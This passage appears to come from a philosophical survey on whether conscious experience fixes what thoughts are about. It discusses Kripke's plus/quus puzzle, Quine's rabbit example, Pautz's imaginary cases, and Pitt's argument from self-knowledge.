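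Papic thinks the reply fails. She distinguishes what an experience feels like from how the world seems to the person who has it. A wall can seem white all day while the experience of looking at it changes with the light. She objects that if defenders appeal to how the world seems, they are explaining representation by something that already represents. If they appeal only to what the experience feels like, they have not said where the conditions for accuracy come from.

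Her example does not clearly separate the two. The defender can say that the world also seems different in the evening, because the wall seems white and dimly lit. The charge of circularity applies only to someone who promises to explain representation in other terms. Papic accepts that her question about what gives representations their contents leaves out the view that content is basic. A defender who takes the aboutness of experience as basic can therefore accept her point, but must give up the claim to have explained that aboutness.

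### From a shape to a function

Even if an experience of roundness settles infinitely many cases, an experience of addition might not. One plate can show a person what roundness is, because the whole property is present in the plate. A single sum can't show what addition is, because 2 and 2 give 4 whether we add them, multiply them, or raise one to the power of the other. More examples rule out multiplication, but no finite number rules out every function like quus.

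Addition is also more exact than anything we see. A figure with ten thousand equal sides looks just like a circle, so the experience of roundness may present a plate only as round or very nearly round. But a function that matches addition except for one enormous sum, where its answer is 1 too high, is not addition. An experience of meaning plus would therefore have to be exact for infinitely many sums at once.

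The defender can point out that thought is often more exact than the senses. René Descartes observed that we cannot picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to distinguish it from one with many more sides, yet we understand what it is. This is a good reason to think understanding is not a kind of picturing. But the comparison with seeing a plate was meant to make it credible that an experience could settle infinitely many cases, and it cannot make it credible that an experience has a kind of exactness that seeing lacks.

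A more promising approach is to build the experience of addition out of simpler ones. Addition is the only function on the whole numbers from 0 upwards that obeys two rules for every x and y: x + 0 = x, and the law that quus breaks, x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. The second rule lets us replace 68 + 57 by (68 + 56) + 1, and so on down to 68 + 0, which is 68 by the first rule. We have then added 1 to 68 fifty-seven times, which gives 125. So if experience settles what the woman means by "one more" and by "every number", it also settles that she means plus.

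It may not be too hard to explain how experience fixes the meaning of "one more", since we can see a row of four dots gain a fifth. "Every number" is harder, because the sceptic can again say it covers only the numbers people can reach. The defender might reply that thinking about every number feels different from thinking about every number people can reach. That may well be true, since anyone can compare the two thoughts, but it doesn't explain how the feeling of thinking about every number covers the numbers nobody can reach, which is what Kripke wanted to know.

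### Counting experiences

Kripke's worry about finite minds suggests a more exact argument, which is not his and which none of the philosophers discussed here gives:

1. There are infinitely many functions like quus, since the limit of 57 could be any other number.
2. No two people have different experiences unless there is some difference between their brains.
3. A human brain can be in only finitely many states that differ enough to make a difference to experience.
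4. So there are infinitely many functions like quus that have no human experience of their own.

Many dualists could accept step 2, since they think laws of nature connect brains with experiences. Step 3 is an idealisation. The brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, and if each were simply firing or silent at a given moment, the number of possible patterns would have about 26 billion digits. In reality the voltage in a nerve cell varies continuously, but random noise makes very small differences unlikely to matter.

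If the argument is sound, it refutes the claim that every function has its own experience, but the phenomenal determination thesis only requires some experiences to have exactly one content each. A shop with a hundred items can give each one an exact price, although there are infinitely many prices it never uses. Similarly, the experience of thinking about plus could belong to plus alone, even if most rival functions have no experience of their own.

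The argument limits how far introspection can help. Pitt treats plus and quus as types of experience that a person can tell apart. This may be right for the original quus, because people who have read Kripke can think about it. But if there is no experience of some other function in the series, a person cannot compare it with the experience of plus. Something about the experience of plus itself would have to exclude such functions.

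Suppose one person has the experience of meaning plus, and another has the experience of meaning a function that departs from plus only for numbers too large for anyone to use. They give the same answer to every sum anybody could ask them, and both say they mean ordinary addition, not quus. The defender has to say that there is a difference in what their thinking is like, although neither could report it.

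Pitt could accept this. He thinks introspection is fallible, and that limits of memory, attention or concepts can stop people from saying exactly what their experience is like. But then nobody can use introspection to show that our own experience is the one that belongs to plus.

### Two responses to the finite-mind argument

Boghossian thinks the finite-mind argument gives us no reason to doubt that states with unlimited reach exist. We already knew that a mental state with a general content applies to endlessly many cases, since the discussion began with that observation. In his view, calling such a state mysterious because it is finite only repeats that we find content puzzling. Kripke would need a further reason to think such states cannot exist, and he does not give one.

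An experience does seem able to settle infinitely many cases. The belief that every whole number has a next one is a finite state of a finite mind, yet a single exception anywhere would make it false. The sceptic will ask what makes its content so general, but asking this doesn't prove that nothing does. Kripke might say that finite things such as sentences and computer programs apply to infinitely many cases only because people interpret them. The experience of roundness matters here because it looks like a finite state that does so without an interpreter.

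However, Boghossian defends primitivism, which does not require thinking to feel like anything. He accepts that primitivism has difficulties, such as explaining how irreducible contents could affect what people do.

Ginsborg looked for a middle way in "Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules" (2011). She agrees that meaning plus involves more than being disposed to give sums, because a machine could have that disposition. Ginsborg adds that the woman takes 125 to be an appropriate answer, given how she has used "+" before, without first identifying a rule that requires it. A child counting in twos may likewise feel that 42 belongs after 40 without being able to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a view on which normativity is more basic than rules.

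Ginsborg's proposal does better than the headache example, since a sense that 125 is the appropriate answer favours 125 over 5. But this sense does not pick out a function by itself. Someone disposed to give the answers of quus might find 5 just as appropriate, so the disposition still has to distinguish addition from quus. And when two numbers are too long for anyone to add, no one has an answer to find appropriate. Ginsborg's view may explain what an adder's attitude contributes to meaning, but it does no more than the dispositional theory to solve the problem of finitude.

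### Later answers from phenomenal intentionality

Defenders have returned to Kripke's problem several times since Strawson claimed that cognitive experience simply delivers determinate content. In a 2022 passage that Papic quotes, Horgan and Graham say that the phenomenal character of experience is "inherently determinately intentional". Pitt's book followed in 2024. None of these works explains how an experience of plus settles the answers to sums that nobody can do. Papic concludes that theories of this kind lack the means to answer Kripke, though she allows that experience might have some still unidentified feature that would answer him.

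The headache argument now has little force, because it shows only that a bare sensation could not make someone mean plus, and the defenders agree. The finite-mind argument does not show that an experience couldn't do so, but Kripke's question of how a finite state could exclude every function like quus is still a good one. We have some idea of how an experience could be about roundness and not quoundness, because we can describe how the plate looks. Nobody has given a similar description for plus. If the defender says it is just a basic fact that the experience covers every sum, Pautz's complaint applies again, because primitivists can treat meaning plus as a basic fact without appealing to experience.

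## Whether experience is fine-grained enough to separate contents

According to Horgan, Tienson and Pitt, thinking of a rabbit is a different experience from thinking of undetached rabbit parts. This can be true only if thinking has a phenomenal character of its own and that character differs between two thoughts that are true in all the same situations. The usual evidence that thinking has such a character comes from contrast cases, pairs of experiences that seem to differ only in what the person is thinking.

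### The contrast cases

Horgan and Tienson's sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" can express two different thoughts with the same sounds, but the hearer's mental imagery can differ too. A hearer who takes the sentence to be about guests may picture an uncle on the sofa, while one who takes it to be about making visits may picture a long drive. The hearer also groups the words differently, since "visiting" describes the relatives on one reading and names an activity on the other.

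Strawson (1994) describes two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom understands French. The same sounds reach both, but their experiences are very different, and Strawson attributes the difference to understanding. This example holds less constant than the first. Pautz points out that someone who doesn't know a language doesn't divide the stream of sound into the same words. That person also forms no images of what the speaker describes, may feel stressed, and isn't ready to ask a sensible question afterwards.

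A third example compares the chiliagon, Descartes's thousand-sided figure, with the megagon, which has a million sides. Nobody can picture the difference, so thoughts about the two can involve the same imagery. But the words involved differ, and it is hard to see how anyone could think about one figure and not the other without a word or numeral.

In *Aphantasia and Conscious Thought* (2023), Preston Lennon argues from people who report that they cannot form mental images. Some of them say that they still think consciously, and they do well on tasks that other people seem to solve by picturing things. Their thinking is roughly the same without the imagery, which is good evidence that conscious thought doesn't need images. It is weaker evidence that thinking has a character of its own, because some people with aphantasia still talk to themselves silently. A thought might also be conscious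 only in the sense that the thinker can report it and reason with it, without there being anything it is like to have it.

### Imagery, inner speech and a stalemate

Pitt lists Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, Joseph Levine, and Michael Tye and Briggs Wright among the critics of contrast arguments. The critics attribute the contrasts to differences in sound, imagery or emotion, or say they cannot find a special experience of thinking in themselves. Psychologists had a similar dispute early in the twentieth century, when Oswald Külpe claimed to have found thoughts without images. Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener objected to his methods, and his opponents attributed the reports to fleeting images and bodily sensations. Pitt thinks this dispute caused the collapse of introspective psychology. He believes the contrast cases do reveal an experience of thinking, but he does not rest his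 own argument on them.

Elisabetta Sacchi has proposed the reverse comparison. A man who speaks English and Italian hears "A cat is on the mat" and then "Un gatto è sul tappeto", and notices that he has understood the same thing twice. Because the sentences sound different, their sounds can't explain what the two experiences share. Pitt finds the example convincing but admits that a critic could attribute the similarity to a general feeling of having understood, or just to the absence of bewilderment.

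If there is an experience of thinking, its defenders have to explain why so many philosophers miss it. Pitt suggests that it is faint and brief, that inner speech drowns it out, and that people overlook it because the search itself involves thinking. He compares our experience of thought to whatever visual experience a flatworm has. This may explain the critics' reports, but it creates a problem for the answer to Quine. The experience would have to be fine-grained enough to distinguish thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about undetached rabbit parts, even though it is so faint that careful observers disagree about whether it exists.

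Carruthers and Veillet also argue that the content of thought is not phenomenal because it leaves no explanatory gap. The taste of pineapple does leave one, since someone could know every physical fact about tasting pineapple without knowing what the taste is like. Pitt replies by imagining Mary in a room where a device stops her from thinking but leaves her senses working. If somebody switched the device off, she might discover what thinking is like, although she had already had every ordinary kind of sensory experience. A critic can insist that her experience would not change, but Pitt claims only that we can conceive of it changing. That is enough to answer Carruthers and Veillet, but not to show that there is an experience of thinking.

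His positive argument is more general. He thinks every kind of conscious state differs from the others in what it is like, as pains differ from tastes. Conscious thoughts are not pains, tastes or sounds. They are not inner sentences either, since we can run through a sentence without understanding it. So they must have a phenomenal character of their own, and each type of thought must have a different one. The argument is valid if thoughts are conscious in the way pains are, but a critic who thinks a conscious thought is merely one we can report and use will reject that assumption.

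### Whether any contrast case reaches the rabbit

Even if the critics are wrong and the contrast cases do reveal an experience of thinking, the thoughts in these cases differ much more than Quine's do. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be true on one reading and false on the other, since relatives may be dull as guests but not as hosts. A chiliagon is never a megagon. The listener who knows no French hardly has a thought about the news at all, so he has no rival thought about it. By contrast, there is a rabbit in the field exactly when there are undetached rabbit parts in it.

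Horgan and Tienson's own comparison, with its tail-subsets, does cover Quine's rival interpretations. But it changes the words as well as the thought, and the second wording is long and peculiar. A fairer test would keep the word the same. Suppose a student learns on Monday that "gavagai" means rabbit and on Tuesday that it means undetached rabbit part. When she hears "Gavagai!" on Tuesday, she may well have a different experience, but she may also remember the new definition or look at the animal's ears and feet, and both of these are sensory differences. If she became so fluent that she did neither, it is far from obvious that any difference would remain.

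Li (2020), in *Phenomenal Intentionality Rejected*, gives an example that keeps the words the same. Two people read "A is red or B is green" and hear it in an inner voice, but one takes "or" to allow both parts to be true and the other takes it to rule that out. Li thinks their experiences need not feel different. This is plausible, since many people have used "or" for years without noticing that it has two senses. A defender has to say that the two senses felt different all along and that these people overlooked it.

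Even a clear difference in experience would answer only part of Quine's question. If thinking "rabbit" feels different from thinking "undetached rabbit part", that is a reason to believe they are two thoughts, but it doesn't show which of them is about rabbits. Sacchi's example of the bilingual raises a similar problem, because the bilingual's sense that "cat" and "gatto" mean the same would be just as accurate if both words applied to undetached cat parts.

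### Structure and number

Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that experience has the right structure to separate thoughts. They begin with sensory experience, where one thought can come with many images and one image with many thoughts. A man who believes that dinner will be meatloaf may picture a plate of meatloaf, his grandmother, who was famous for hers, or the rock singer Meat Loaf. Someone else could picture the same plate while thinking that soy loaf is a healthier snack. They note that Robert Wilson made a similar point about one thought and many experiences in 2003.

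The phenomenal determination thesis allows two people to think the same thing with different experiences, so only half of this counts against it. The thesis faces a problem if the same experience can accompany different thoughts. The meatloaf example shows that the same image can accompany different thoughts, but defenders such as Horgan and Tienson never thought that images alone fixed content.

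The next step concerns the supposed non-sensory experience. There is no limit to the number of thoughts a person could have, because we can always combine old concepts in new ways. If each thought had a simple, unstructured feel, a finite mind would need an unlimited stock of them. So the feels must be made of parts, as thoughts are. Bailey and Richards show why a mere collection of parts is not enough, using two sentences:

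- Undetached rabbit parts have tail subsets.
- There are subsets and there are rabbit tails and there are undetached rabbit parts.

An experience with one element for subsets, one for tails and one for undetached parts would fit both sentences, although they say different things. To distinguish them, something in the experience would have to correspond to how the elements are combined. Bailey and Richards think we believe in such a structure only because we already know how the thought is structured, which suggests that the thought shapes the experience rather than the reverse. This is awkward for anyone who says that a thought has its content because of what it is like. It matters less to Pitt, who identifies the content with the experience.

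### Defenders who find thinking too thin

Some philosophers who think all content comes from consciousness agree with the critics that thinking has too little phenomenal character to fix what thoughts are about. Loar, who traced the directedness of thought back to the senses, is one of them.

David Bourget separates believing something from grasping it. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), he gives the example of a person who has never seen colours. She can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, perhaps because people have told her so, but she doesn't grasp what she believes. Bourget thinks that grasping requires an experience with the relevant content. On his view, people's beliefs often have more content than their experience supplies, and the extra content is derived.

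Angela Mendelovici, in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), holds that when we think, we usually have something like a gist in mind. A man thinking about bachelors doesn't have being unmarried and being male in mind, but he would agree on reflection that this is what he means. Mendelovici says that he represents the fuller content because he takes the gist to stand for it.

These views fit most people's experience of thinking better than Pitt's does. But they can't answer Quine and Kripke as quickly, because they rely on links, testimony and dispositions to explain oneself, which the puzzles called into question. The man who explains "bachelor" uses more concepts, each with its own thin experience, and a sceptic can reinterpret those too, as Kripke's sceptic did with "count". To stop this, the thin view needs either basic contents that experience fixes completely or help from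 something like Lewis's naturalness.

### Pautz's imaginary people

Pautz goes further than the thin view. He argues that even if there is an experience of thinking, it doesn't fix what anyone thinks. His cases rely on his point that an experience distinct from all sensory experience should be able to vary independently of it.

Charlie has the experience that, according to Horgan and Tienson, guarantees the belief that there is a picture on the wall behind him. But the sentence running through his mind is "There is a clock on the wall", which he understands. He is ready to imagine a clock, and if someone asked him the time, he would turn round and look at the wall. The phenomenal determination thesis implies that he believes there is a picture there, but Pautz thinks everything else about him rules this out.

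The next case is a baby who briefly has the experience of thinking that two plus two equals four. Pautz adds that requiring a rich network of other states, as Horgan and Tienson do in one place, would not help. Charlie has a rich mental life. Even the baby has many other experiences and thoughts, though the baby cannot count.

Elmer is a hunter who says "There's a rabbit". In the first version of his case, the experiences that normally go with thinking "rabbit" and thinking "undetached rabbit part" are swapped in him, while his sight, inner speech and behaviour are unchanged. On the defenders' view, he is now thinking of an undetached rabbit part, although he is looking at the whole animal and insists that he means the rabbit, not a part of it. Pautz calls this absurd. He adds that the thesis would also allow a duplicate of Elmer who thinks of a spaceship every time he sees a rabbit and says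 "rabbit".

The spaceship example is more damaging. Elmer insists that he means the rabbit, but this is weak evidence, because a man who thought of undetached rabbit parts whenever he said "rabbit" would say the same thing, as Quine's argument about rival translation manuals implies. So a defender could accept that the swapped Elmer is thinking of parts. It is much harder to accept that he is thinking of a spaceship while he looks at a rabbit, loads his gun and plans dinner.

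In the second version, Elmer and everyone else lack the experience of thinking but are otherwise just like us. Pautz argues that Elmer's thoughts would be exactly as determinate as ours, since all the evidence, including what he would say about them, is the same. Terence Horgan, by contrast, has used cases of this kind to argue that thinking does have a phenomenal character of its own. Pautz replies that he cannot even imagine the difference its absence would make. In his example, a friend says "Let's go to the bar later", and you picture the bar and ask what time. The challenge is to imagine the same sounds, picture and question with all the experience of thinking removed. Strawson suggested that you would be very bored. Pautz objects that someone with exactly your feelings would not be bored, and that boredom would be a single change where there ought to be a great many.

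Nemo is the reverse of this Elmer. He has all the experiences of thinking but no sensory experience, not even imagery or inner speech. According to the thesis, he believes that a picture is hanging on a wall behind him, though he has never seen a wall or experienced anything as being behind him. Pautz takes this to be plainly impossible. Kriegel, however, asked readers to imagine someone very like Nemo doing mathematics, as evidence that thinking has a character of its own. Whether Nemo seems impossible may depend on which thought he has, since a belief about a wall seems to need the senses much more than a belief about numbers does.

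### What the cases support

Pautz concludes that facts about content depend entirely on sensory and functional facts. On his view, two populations alike in all their sensory experiences, and in how their inner states relate to one another, to behaviour and to the world, would think the same things. He calls this sensory-functional supervenience, and his phenomenal functionalism is one way of explaining it.

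Supervenience implies that if Elmer with the experience of thinking has a thought about a rabbit and not its parts, so does Elmer without that experience. But supervenience alone is also consistent with there being no fact about whether either Elmer is thinking of the rabbit or of its parts. Pautz needs his further claims about attention and the best interpretation to rule this out.

The defenders can reply that the cases are impossible, as Siewert does with the baby. Pautz asks why they are impossible if the experience of thinking is distinct from the rest. One answer is that distinct things are not always independent. Pitch and loudness are different features of a tone, yet nobody could hear a pitch with no loudness. Perhaps thinking similarly needs some sensory experience. This would rule out Nemo, but not Charlie or the swapped Elmer. Their cases depend on an experience of thinking occurring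 with the wrong sensory experience, and a given pitch can come with almost any loudness. To exclude them, the defenders need a specific connection between each thought and the images, words and actions that suit it.

Pautz doubts that connections between the experience of thinking and a person's dispositions could be basic facts about the world. He asks whether having the experience of thinking about a picture would require a person to be disposed to imagine a picture and not a clock, and how this would apply to people who rarely imagine anything. Any boundary around the required dispositions seems vague, and he thinks basic principles should not be vague.

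Defenders could also accept the cases and weaken the thesis. They would say that Charlie shares some narrow content with an ordinary person who thinks about a picture, but that words such as "picture" do not capture it. Pautz says that unless someone can at least hint at what this content is, we have no reason to believe in it. It also would not help the defenders, because a content that fits neither "rabbit" nor "undetached rabbit part" does not settle which of them Elmer is thinking of.

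### What perception can separate

White also rejects cognitive phenomenology and expects thoughts to get their determinacy partly from perception. So he tries to show that phenomenal character settles what we perceive, starting with attention. In a 2004 experiment by Carrasco and colleagues, people kept their eyes on a point between two striped patches after a brief cue had drawn their attention to the left, the right or the centre. They then reported the tilt of whichever patch seemed to have the higher contrast. They tended to choose the patch they were attending to, as if attention had raised its contrast. Beck and Schneider replied in 2017 that people forced to choose between equal patches pick the one that stands out more. When people were asked instead whether the two contrasts were the same, attention didn't affect their answers. White thinks attention affects content either way, because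 even if it doesn't change how the patch looks, it still picks out the patch as what the experience is about.

Attention needs something to select, and the visual system supplies it by grouping parts of a scene according to Gestalt principles, for instance because they are close together, similar in colour or moving together. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out look like three whole discs with a white triangle lying on top. The triangle looks brighter than the white page around it, though it isn't. White argues that we could not call this an illusion unless the experience represented a triangle, and that the way the figure looks best explains why it represents one.

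He applies the same idea to the rabbit. Its outline is closed and its parts are alike in colour and texture, so we see one thing and not an assortment. Its front and back move off together, so we see one lasting animal and not a succession of brief stages. This is the most specific proposal any defender has made, and it excludes some rivals. If the experience presents something that lasts, a thing that exists only for a moment doesn't match it. But a whole series of rabbit stages also lasts, and all the rabbit's parts, still joined together, have the same closed outline as the rabbit and run off in the same direction. Grouping separates the rabbit from a heap of pieces, but Quine never proposed a heap of pieces as a rival.

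Experience might also play no part in fixing content. Attention and grouping could fix it through unconscious processing in the brain, with phenomenal character as a side effect. White replies that without the experience we would have little reason to think that attention and grouping affect content. This is true, but it concerns how we find out about content, not what fixes it. He also discusses people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field yet can guess quite reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Some state in them seems to represent the line without any experience of it. White answers that unconscious states of this kind have settled content only through their normal role in producing conscious ones. This answer relies on the failure of theories on which causes or functions fix content, so it presupposes something close to premise 2.

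Li denies that the phenomenal character of a visual experience settles even its narrow content. Li takes the narrow content of our colour experience of a red ball to be, roughly, that the ball has whatever surface property normally causes experiences like this one. Suppose that creatures on a planet like ours had colour experiences that changed at random, so that a ball in steady light could look red one moment and green the next. They would not treat the colour in their experience as a sign of anything on the ball's surface. If one of them happened to have an experience with exactly the same phenomenal character as ours when we see a red ball, its narrow content would be different.

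A defender might say that a whole lifetime of experience fixes content, even if a single experience doesn't. Li replies that one of these creatures could, by luck, have the same experiences in the same order as a human for its entire life. It might come to believe that colours go with surfaces, but this would be a discovery and not part of what its experience represented. However, nothing in such an orderly life would suggest to the creature that its colours were random. Li's argument also assumes that the content of an experience depends on how the creature understands it. Defenders can say that the ball looks red to both the human and the creature, and that the creatures whose colours keep changing have merely learned not to trust their eyes.

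Tim Bayne and Tom McClelland (2016) raise the opposite problem, which Pitt calls the matching content challenge. A person can see a particular shade of blue and can also think of it. The two states seem to have the same content but are nothing alike as experiences. This threatens Pitt's claim that content and character are identical. The claim that each character fixes one content is unaffected, since two characters could fix the same one.

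In 2009 he answered that seeing is richer than thinking, and that pictures and sentences have different kinds of content. He now agrees that neither answer works for a single shade of blue, and he separates content from reference. Seeing the shade and thinking of it have different contents but refer to the same colour, much as "the evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to Venus. On this view any difference in experience is a difference in content, so content is at least as fine-grained as experience. But two experiences can then differ in content and still be about the same thing. So even if the walker's thought of a rabbit has its own distinctive character, that alone doesn't show that it refers to the animal and not to its undetached parts.

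## The argument from knowing what one is thinking

The walker can normally just tell that she is thinking of a rabbit, while other people have to go by what she says or where she is looking. Pitt (2004) argued in *The Phenomenology of Cognition* that she could not do this unless thinking had a phenomenal character of its own. This argument does not start from Quine's or Kripke's puzzles, so it could support cognitive phenomenology even if physical facts fixed what people think.

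### Three abilities

The argument is about conscious thoughts at the moment they occur. Pitt calls a person's knowledge of them "Immediate" if it is conscious, comes from introspection and does not rest on inference. He thinks that people can normally do three things in this way, and he matches each with a claim about what thinking is like:

| What a person can do | What thinking must be like | Term |
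| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell a thought from other conscious states, such as an itch or a sound | Thoughts have a kind of phenomenal character that no other state has | Proprietary |
| Tell one thought from another | Different thoughts have different characters | Distinctive |
| Identify a thought as the thought it is, for instance that snow is cold | The character of a thought gives it its content | Individuative |

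The argument's premises are that we can identify our conscious thoughts Immediately, and that we could not do this unless each type of thought had a proprietary, distinctive and individuative character. The conclusion is that each type has such a character. Pitt (2008), in *Intentional psychologism*, calls this a transcendental argument because it reasons from an ability we have to what must be true for us to have it. He does not claim that we are never wrong about our thoughts, or that thinking a given thought is the same experience for everyone.

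To explain the third ability, Pitt borrows a distinction from Dretske. Someone can see a dog, in the sense that it stands out to her from the grass, without knowing what it is. To see *that* it is a dog, she must also believe that it is one because of how it looks. Similarly, a person who attends to a thought picks it out from the rest of her mind, and can then recognise it as the thought that snow is cold. Pitt thinks this requires the thought to appear to her in some way, as the dog does.

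But the way something looks can be good evidence of what it is without making it what it is. In strange lighting a green apple might look brown, and someone who knew about the lighting could tell from its brown look that it was green. Pitt replies that this cannot happen with conscious states. Nobody could recognise a pain by its feeling pleasant, he argues, because being a pain and feeling painful are the same thing. He concludes that if a person knows which thought she is having from the way it appears to her, its appearance must make it that thought.

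The comparison with pain assumes what the argument is supposed to establish. A pain is nothing more than a certain feeling, but a thought about snow may be more than a certain appearance. Each thought might instead come with an experience that lets the thinker recognise it, as a ringtone lets her recognise a caller. That would account for the first two abilities. Pitt's best answer is that a ringtone identifies a caller only for someone who already knows whose it is, but thinkers never have to learn which experience goes with which thought. Pitt came to think that the argument proves more than he first claimed. He reasons that a person can introspect the content of her thought but not a relation between her thought and an abstract proposition, so the thought's phenomenal character must be its content and not merely identify it.

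### Whether we infer what we think

Someone could reject the first premise by denying that this knowledge is immediate. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, opposes the common assumption that people have privileged access to what they think.

Pitt argues that inference cannot explain all such knowledge. Suppose the walker had to infer what she was thinking from other thoughts. To know by introspection that she had drawn this inference, she would have to identify the thoughts in it. If that always took another inference, she would never finish. So she must be able to identify some thoughts without inference.

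This works well against the idea that we learn what we are thinking by conscious reasoning. It works less well if the interpreting is unconscious, because then the walker need not identify its steps. Pitt answers that her knowledge would then not really be introspective, since she could find nothing in the thought itself that would reveal its content. That may be so, but a defender of interpretation can accept it and say that the knowledge only seems introspective.

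### Levine's reliable mechanism

Levine accepts that people know their own thoughts but explains this differently. In his 2011 paper "On the Phenomenology of Thought", he assumes that thinking consists in having sentence-like brain states in a code called mentalese. When the walker thinks that there is a rabbit, a mechanism produces a second state, which represents her as thinking that there is a rabbit. If the mechanism is reliable, the second state counts as knowledge, whether or not there is anything it is like to think the thought. Levine calls this explicit self-knowledge. There is also an implicit kind, which comes with having the thought at all. Levine says that to have it is "just to think with understanding" (quoted in Pitt 2011, *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content*).

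Pitt had already considered such a mechanism in 2004. He objected that it might cause a person to have a true belief about her thought without her recognising the thought, just as a dog might cause her to believe that a dog was there without her seeing that it was a dog. His reply to Levine adds two further points.

One problem is how the walker knows what the second state represents. On most theories that use mentalese, the content of a sentence depends on its causes or its links to other sentences. Pitt says that merely having such a sentence in one's brain would then no more reveal its content than copying out a sentence reveals its meaning. A third state could represent the content of the second, but the same problem would arise for it. He compares the mechanism to one that posts messages on a board in a language nobody can read. On his own view, the regress never starts, because having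 a conscious thought is a way of knowing it. Someone who eats sea urchin without knowing what it is still knows what it tastes like, and can later learn that it was sea urchin. In the same way, he says, the belief that one is having a thought rests on a simpler acquaintance with the thought.

Pitt also points out that people can choose to examine their own minds, and may notice a song that has been in their head all day or the thought that they are condemned to be free. An automatic mechanism might explain why "I'm in pain!" pops into someone's head, but he doesn't think it can explain a judgement that she makes deliberately after examining her own mind.

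Levine has reasonable answers to both points. Nobody has to read her own mentalese, because the sentences work by affecting what she infers, says and does. Pitt agrees that having a thought is enough for the simplest kind of knowledge of it, so the dispute is about whether this requires the thought to be an experience. A process can also be automatic even if a person starts it on purpose. For example, we decide when to look at something, but our eyes focus automatically. *On the Self-Knowledge Argument for Cognitive Phenomenology* (2019) objects that Pitt assumes we judge what we are thinking by recognising distinctive experiences, as we do with sights and smells, an assumption many of his opponents would deny. Levine made a similar complaint in a talk, rejecting the argument as question-begging, according to The Brains Blog's *Levine on the Phenomenology of Thought*.

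### Looking outwards

Another group of theories holds that we find out about our minds by attending to the world. Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Richard Moran later developed the idea, and Alex Byrne turned it into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p.

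This looks like a terrible rule, because the fact that a shop is closed is no evidence that anyone believes it is, and "if p, believe that Fred believes that p" would produce many false beliefs about Fred. But Byrne points out that a person can follow his rule only when she has recognised that p, which involves believing it, so following the rule always gives her a true belief about herself.

Pitt objects that the rule is circular. Someone has no reason to apply it unless she knows that she has recognised that p, and then she already knows that she believes that p. In his example, a crane is about to drop a grand piano on the spot where you will be in ten seconds. This is a reason to cross the street, but you won't act on it if you don't know about it. However, you only need to know that the piano is about to fall, and you can cross the street without considering whether you believe this.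 Someone who recognises that a shop is closed may likewise conclude directly that she believes it is closed.

Pitt's argument is stronger for mere thinking than for believing. A person can entertain the thought that the moon is made of cheese without taking it to be true, so nothing about the moon gives her a reason to conclude that she is thinking this. Byrne suggests that she can treat her inner speech as a voice, and conclude that she is thinking what it has said. Pitt imagines the voice saying "You can take that stock to the bank!", which might be about shares and a financial institution or about cattle and a river. She has to understand the words in one of these ways before she can use them as evidence, and Pitt holds that understanding them is already thinking the thought. More generally, rules like Byrne's may explain how people know that they believe something rather than merely hope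 it, but people can follow these rules only if they already know what they believe or hope.

### Pautz's two objections

Even if all these rivals fail, it may not follow that thoughts have a phenomenal character. Pautz notes that Pitt explains self-knowledge by direct acquaintance, and that the idea of acquaintance is not limited to phenomenal states. Bertrand Russell, whose term it was, allowed in 1912 that we can be acquainted with two plus two equalling four. So people might be acquainted with their thoughts even if there were nothing it was like to think them.

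Pitt would reply that a state cannot be conscious without being conscious in some particular way, and that all such ways are phenomenal. In his 2024 book, he compares this to the principle that a physical object must have some shape, and calls it a very strong intuition for which he has no argument. The second premise depends heavily on this intuition, which many critics of cognitive phenomenology do not share.

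Pautz also returns to people who lack the experience of thinking but are otherwise just like us. One of them sees a round tomato, and the sentence "that's a round tomato" runs through his mind. He understands it and agrees with it. Without any conscious inference, he also agrees with the sentence "I believe that's a round tomato". This belief about himself is true, and not by luck. It also doesn't come to him out of nowhere, since it fits his inner speech and everything he does. Pautz concludes that the man knows what he believes in the same special way as we do, so this kind of knowledge does not require cognitive phenomenology.

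Pitt would probably say that such a man has no conscious thoughts to know about. But Pautz needs to assume only that the man has beliefs with some content, which is hard to deny. That content need not be as determinate as ours. Pautz's example suggests that people could know their own thoughts even if those thoughts were indeterminate, and an account of self-knowledge that does not mention experience explains how they could.

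### When the report contains the thought

Tyler Burge and Donald Davidson held that the content of a thought can depend on the thinker's surroundings and history. This seems to imply that the walker would have to investigate her past to find out what she was thinking. Pitt reports that Burge, Davidson and most others who accept wide content deny this, because whatever gives her thought its content also fixes the content of her thought about that thought.

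Burge's 1988 version relies on the fact that the thought "I am thinking that there is a rabbit" contains the thought that there is a rabbit. The walker can't think the first without thinking the second, so the first must be true whenever the walker thinks it. Similarly, anyone who writes "I am writing the word 'rabbit'" makes the sentence true by writing it, even if they are copying it and know no English.

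In "First Person Authority" (1984), Davidson asked why we normally take a speaker's word for what she believes. A hearer has to interpret her words and may get them wrong, but she does not have to interpret them in this way. If we ask what she means by "rabbit", she can hardly do better than use the word again, which is safe because it means the same the second time.

Boghossian has objected to this kind of account because, when a person judges that she was thinking of a rabbit a moment ago, the earlier thought is over and cannot be part of her judgement. He also doubts that the account explains how people distinguish their thoughts by their contents. These objections are good reasons to think Burge has not explained all self-knowledge, but they do not affect his point about present thoughts.

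Now suppose Quine was right, and there is no fact about whether the walker is thinking of a rabbit, of undetached rabbit parts or of a rabbit stage. Her report about her own thought would be indeterminate in the same way:

| If "rabbit" applies to | Her thought is that there is | She reports that she is thinking that there is | Is the report true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rabbits | A rabbit | A rabbit | Yes |
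| Undetached rabbit parts | An undetached rabbit part | An undetached rabbit part | Yes |
| Rabbit stages | A rabbit stage | A rabbit stage | Yes |

Her report could be false only if she meant a rabbit in the thought and a rabbit part in the report, and Burge's point rules this out. So the report is true on every interpretation, and she would be just as sure of it whichever interpretation were correct. Adding "and I don't mean undetached rabbit parts" would not help, because a sceptic can reinterpret those words too. Davidson accepted a version of Quine's view that reference is not settled, but still thought that speakers have authority over what they mean.

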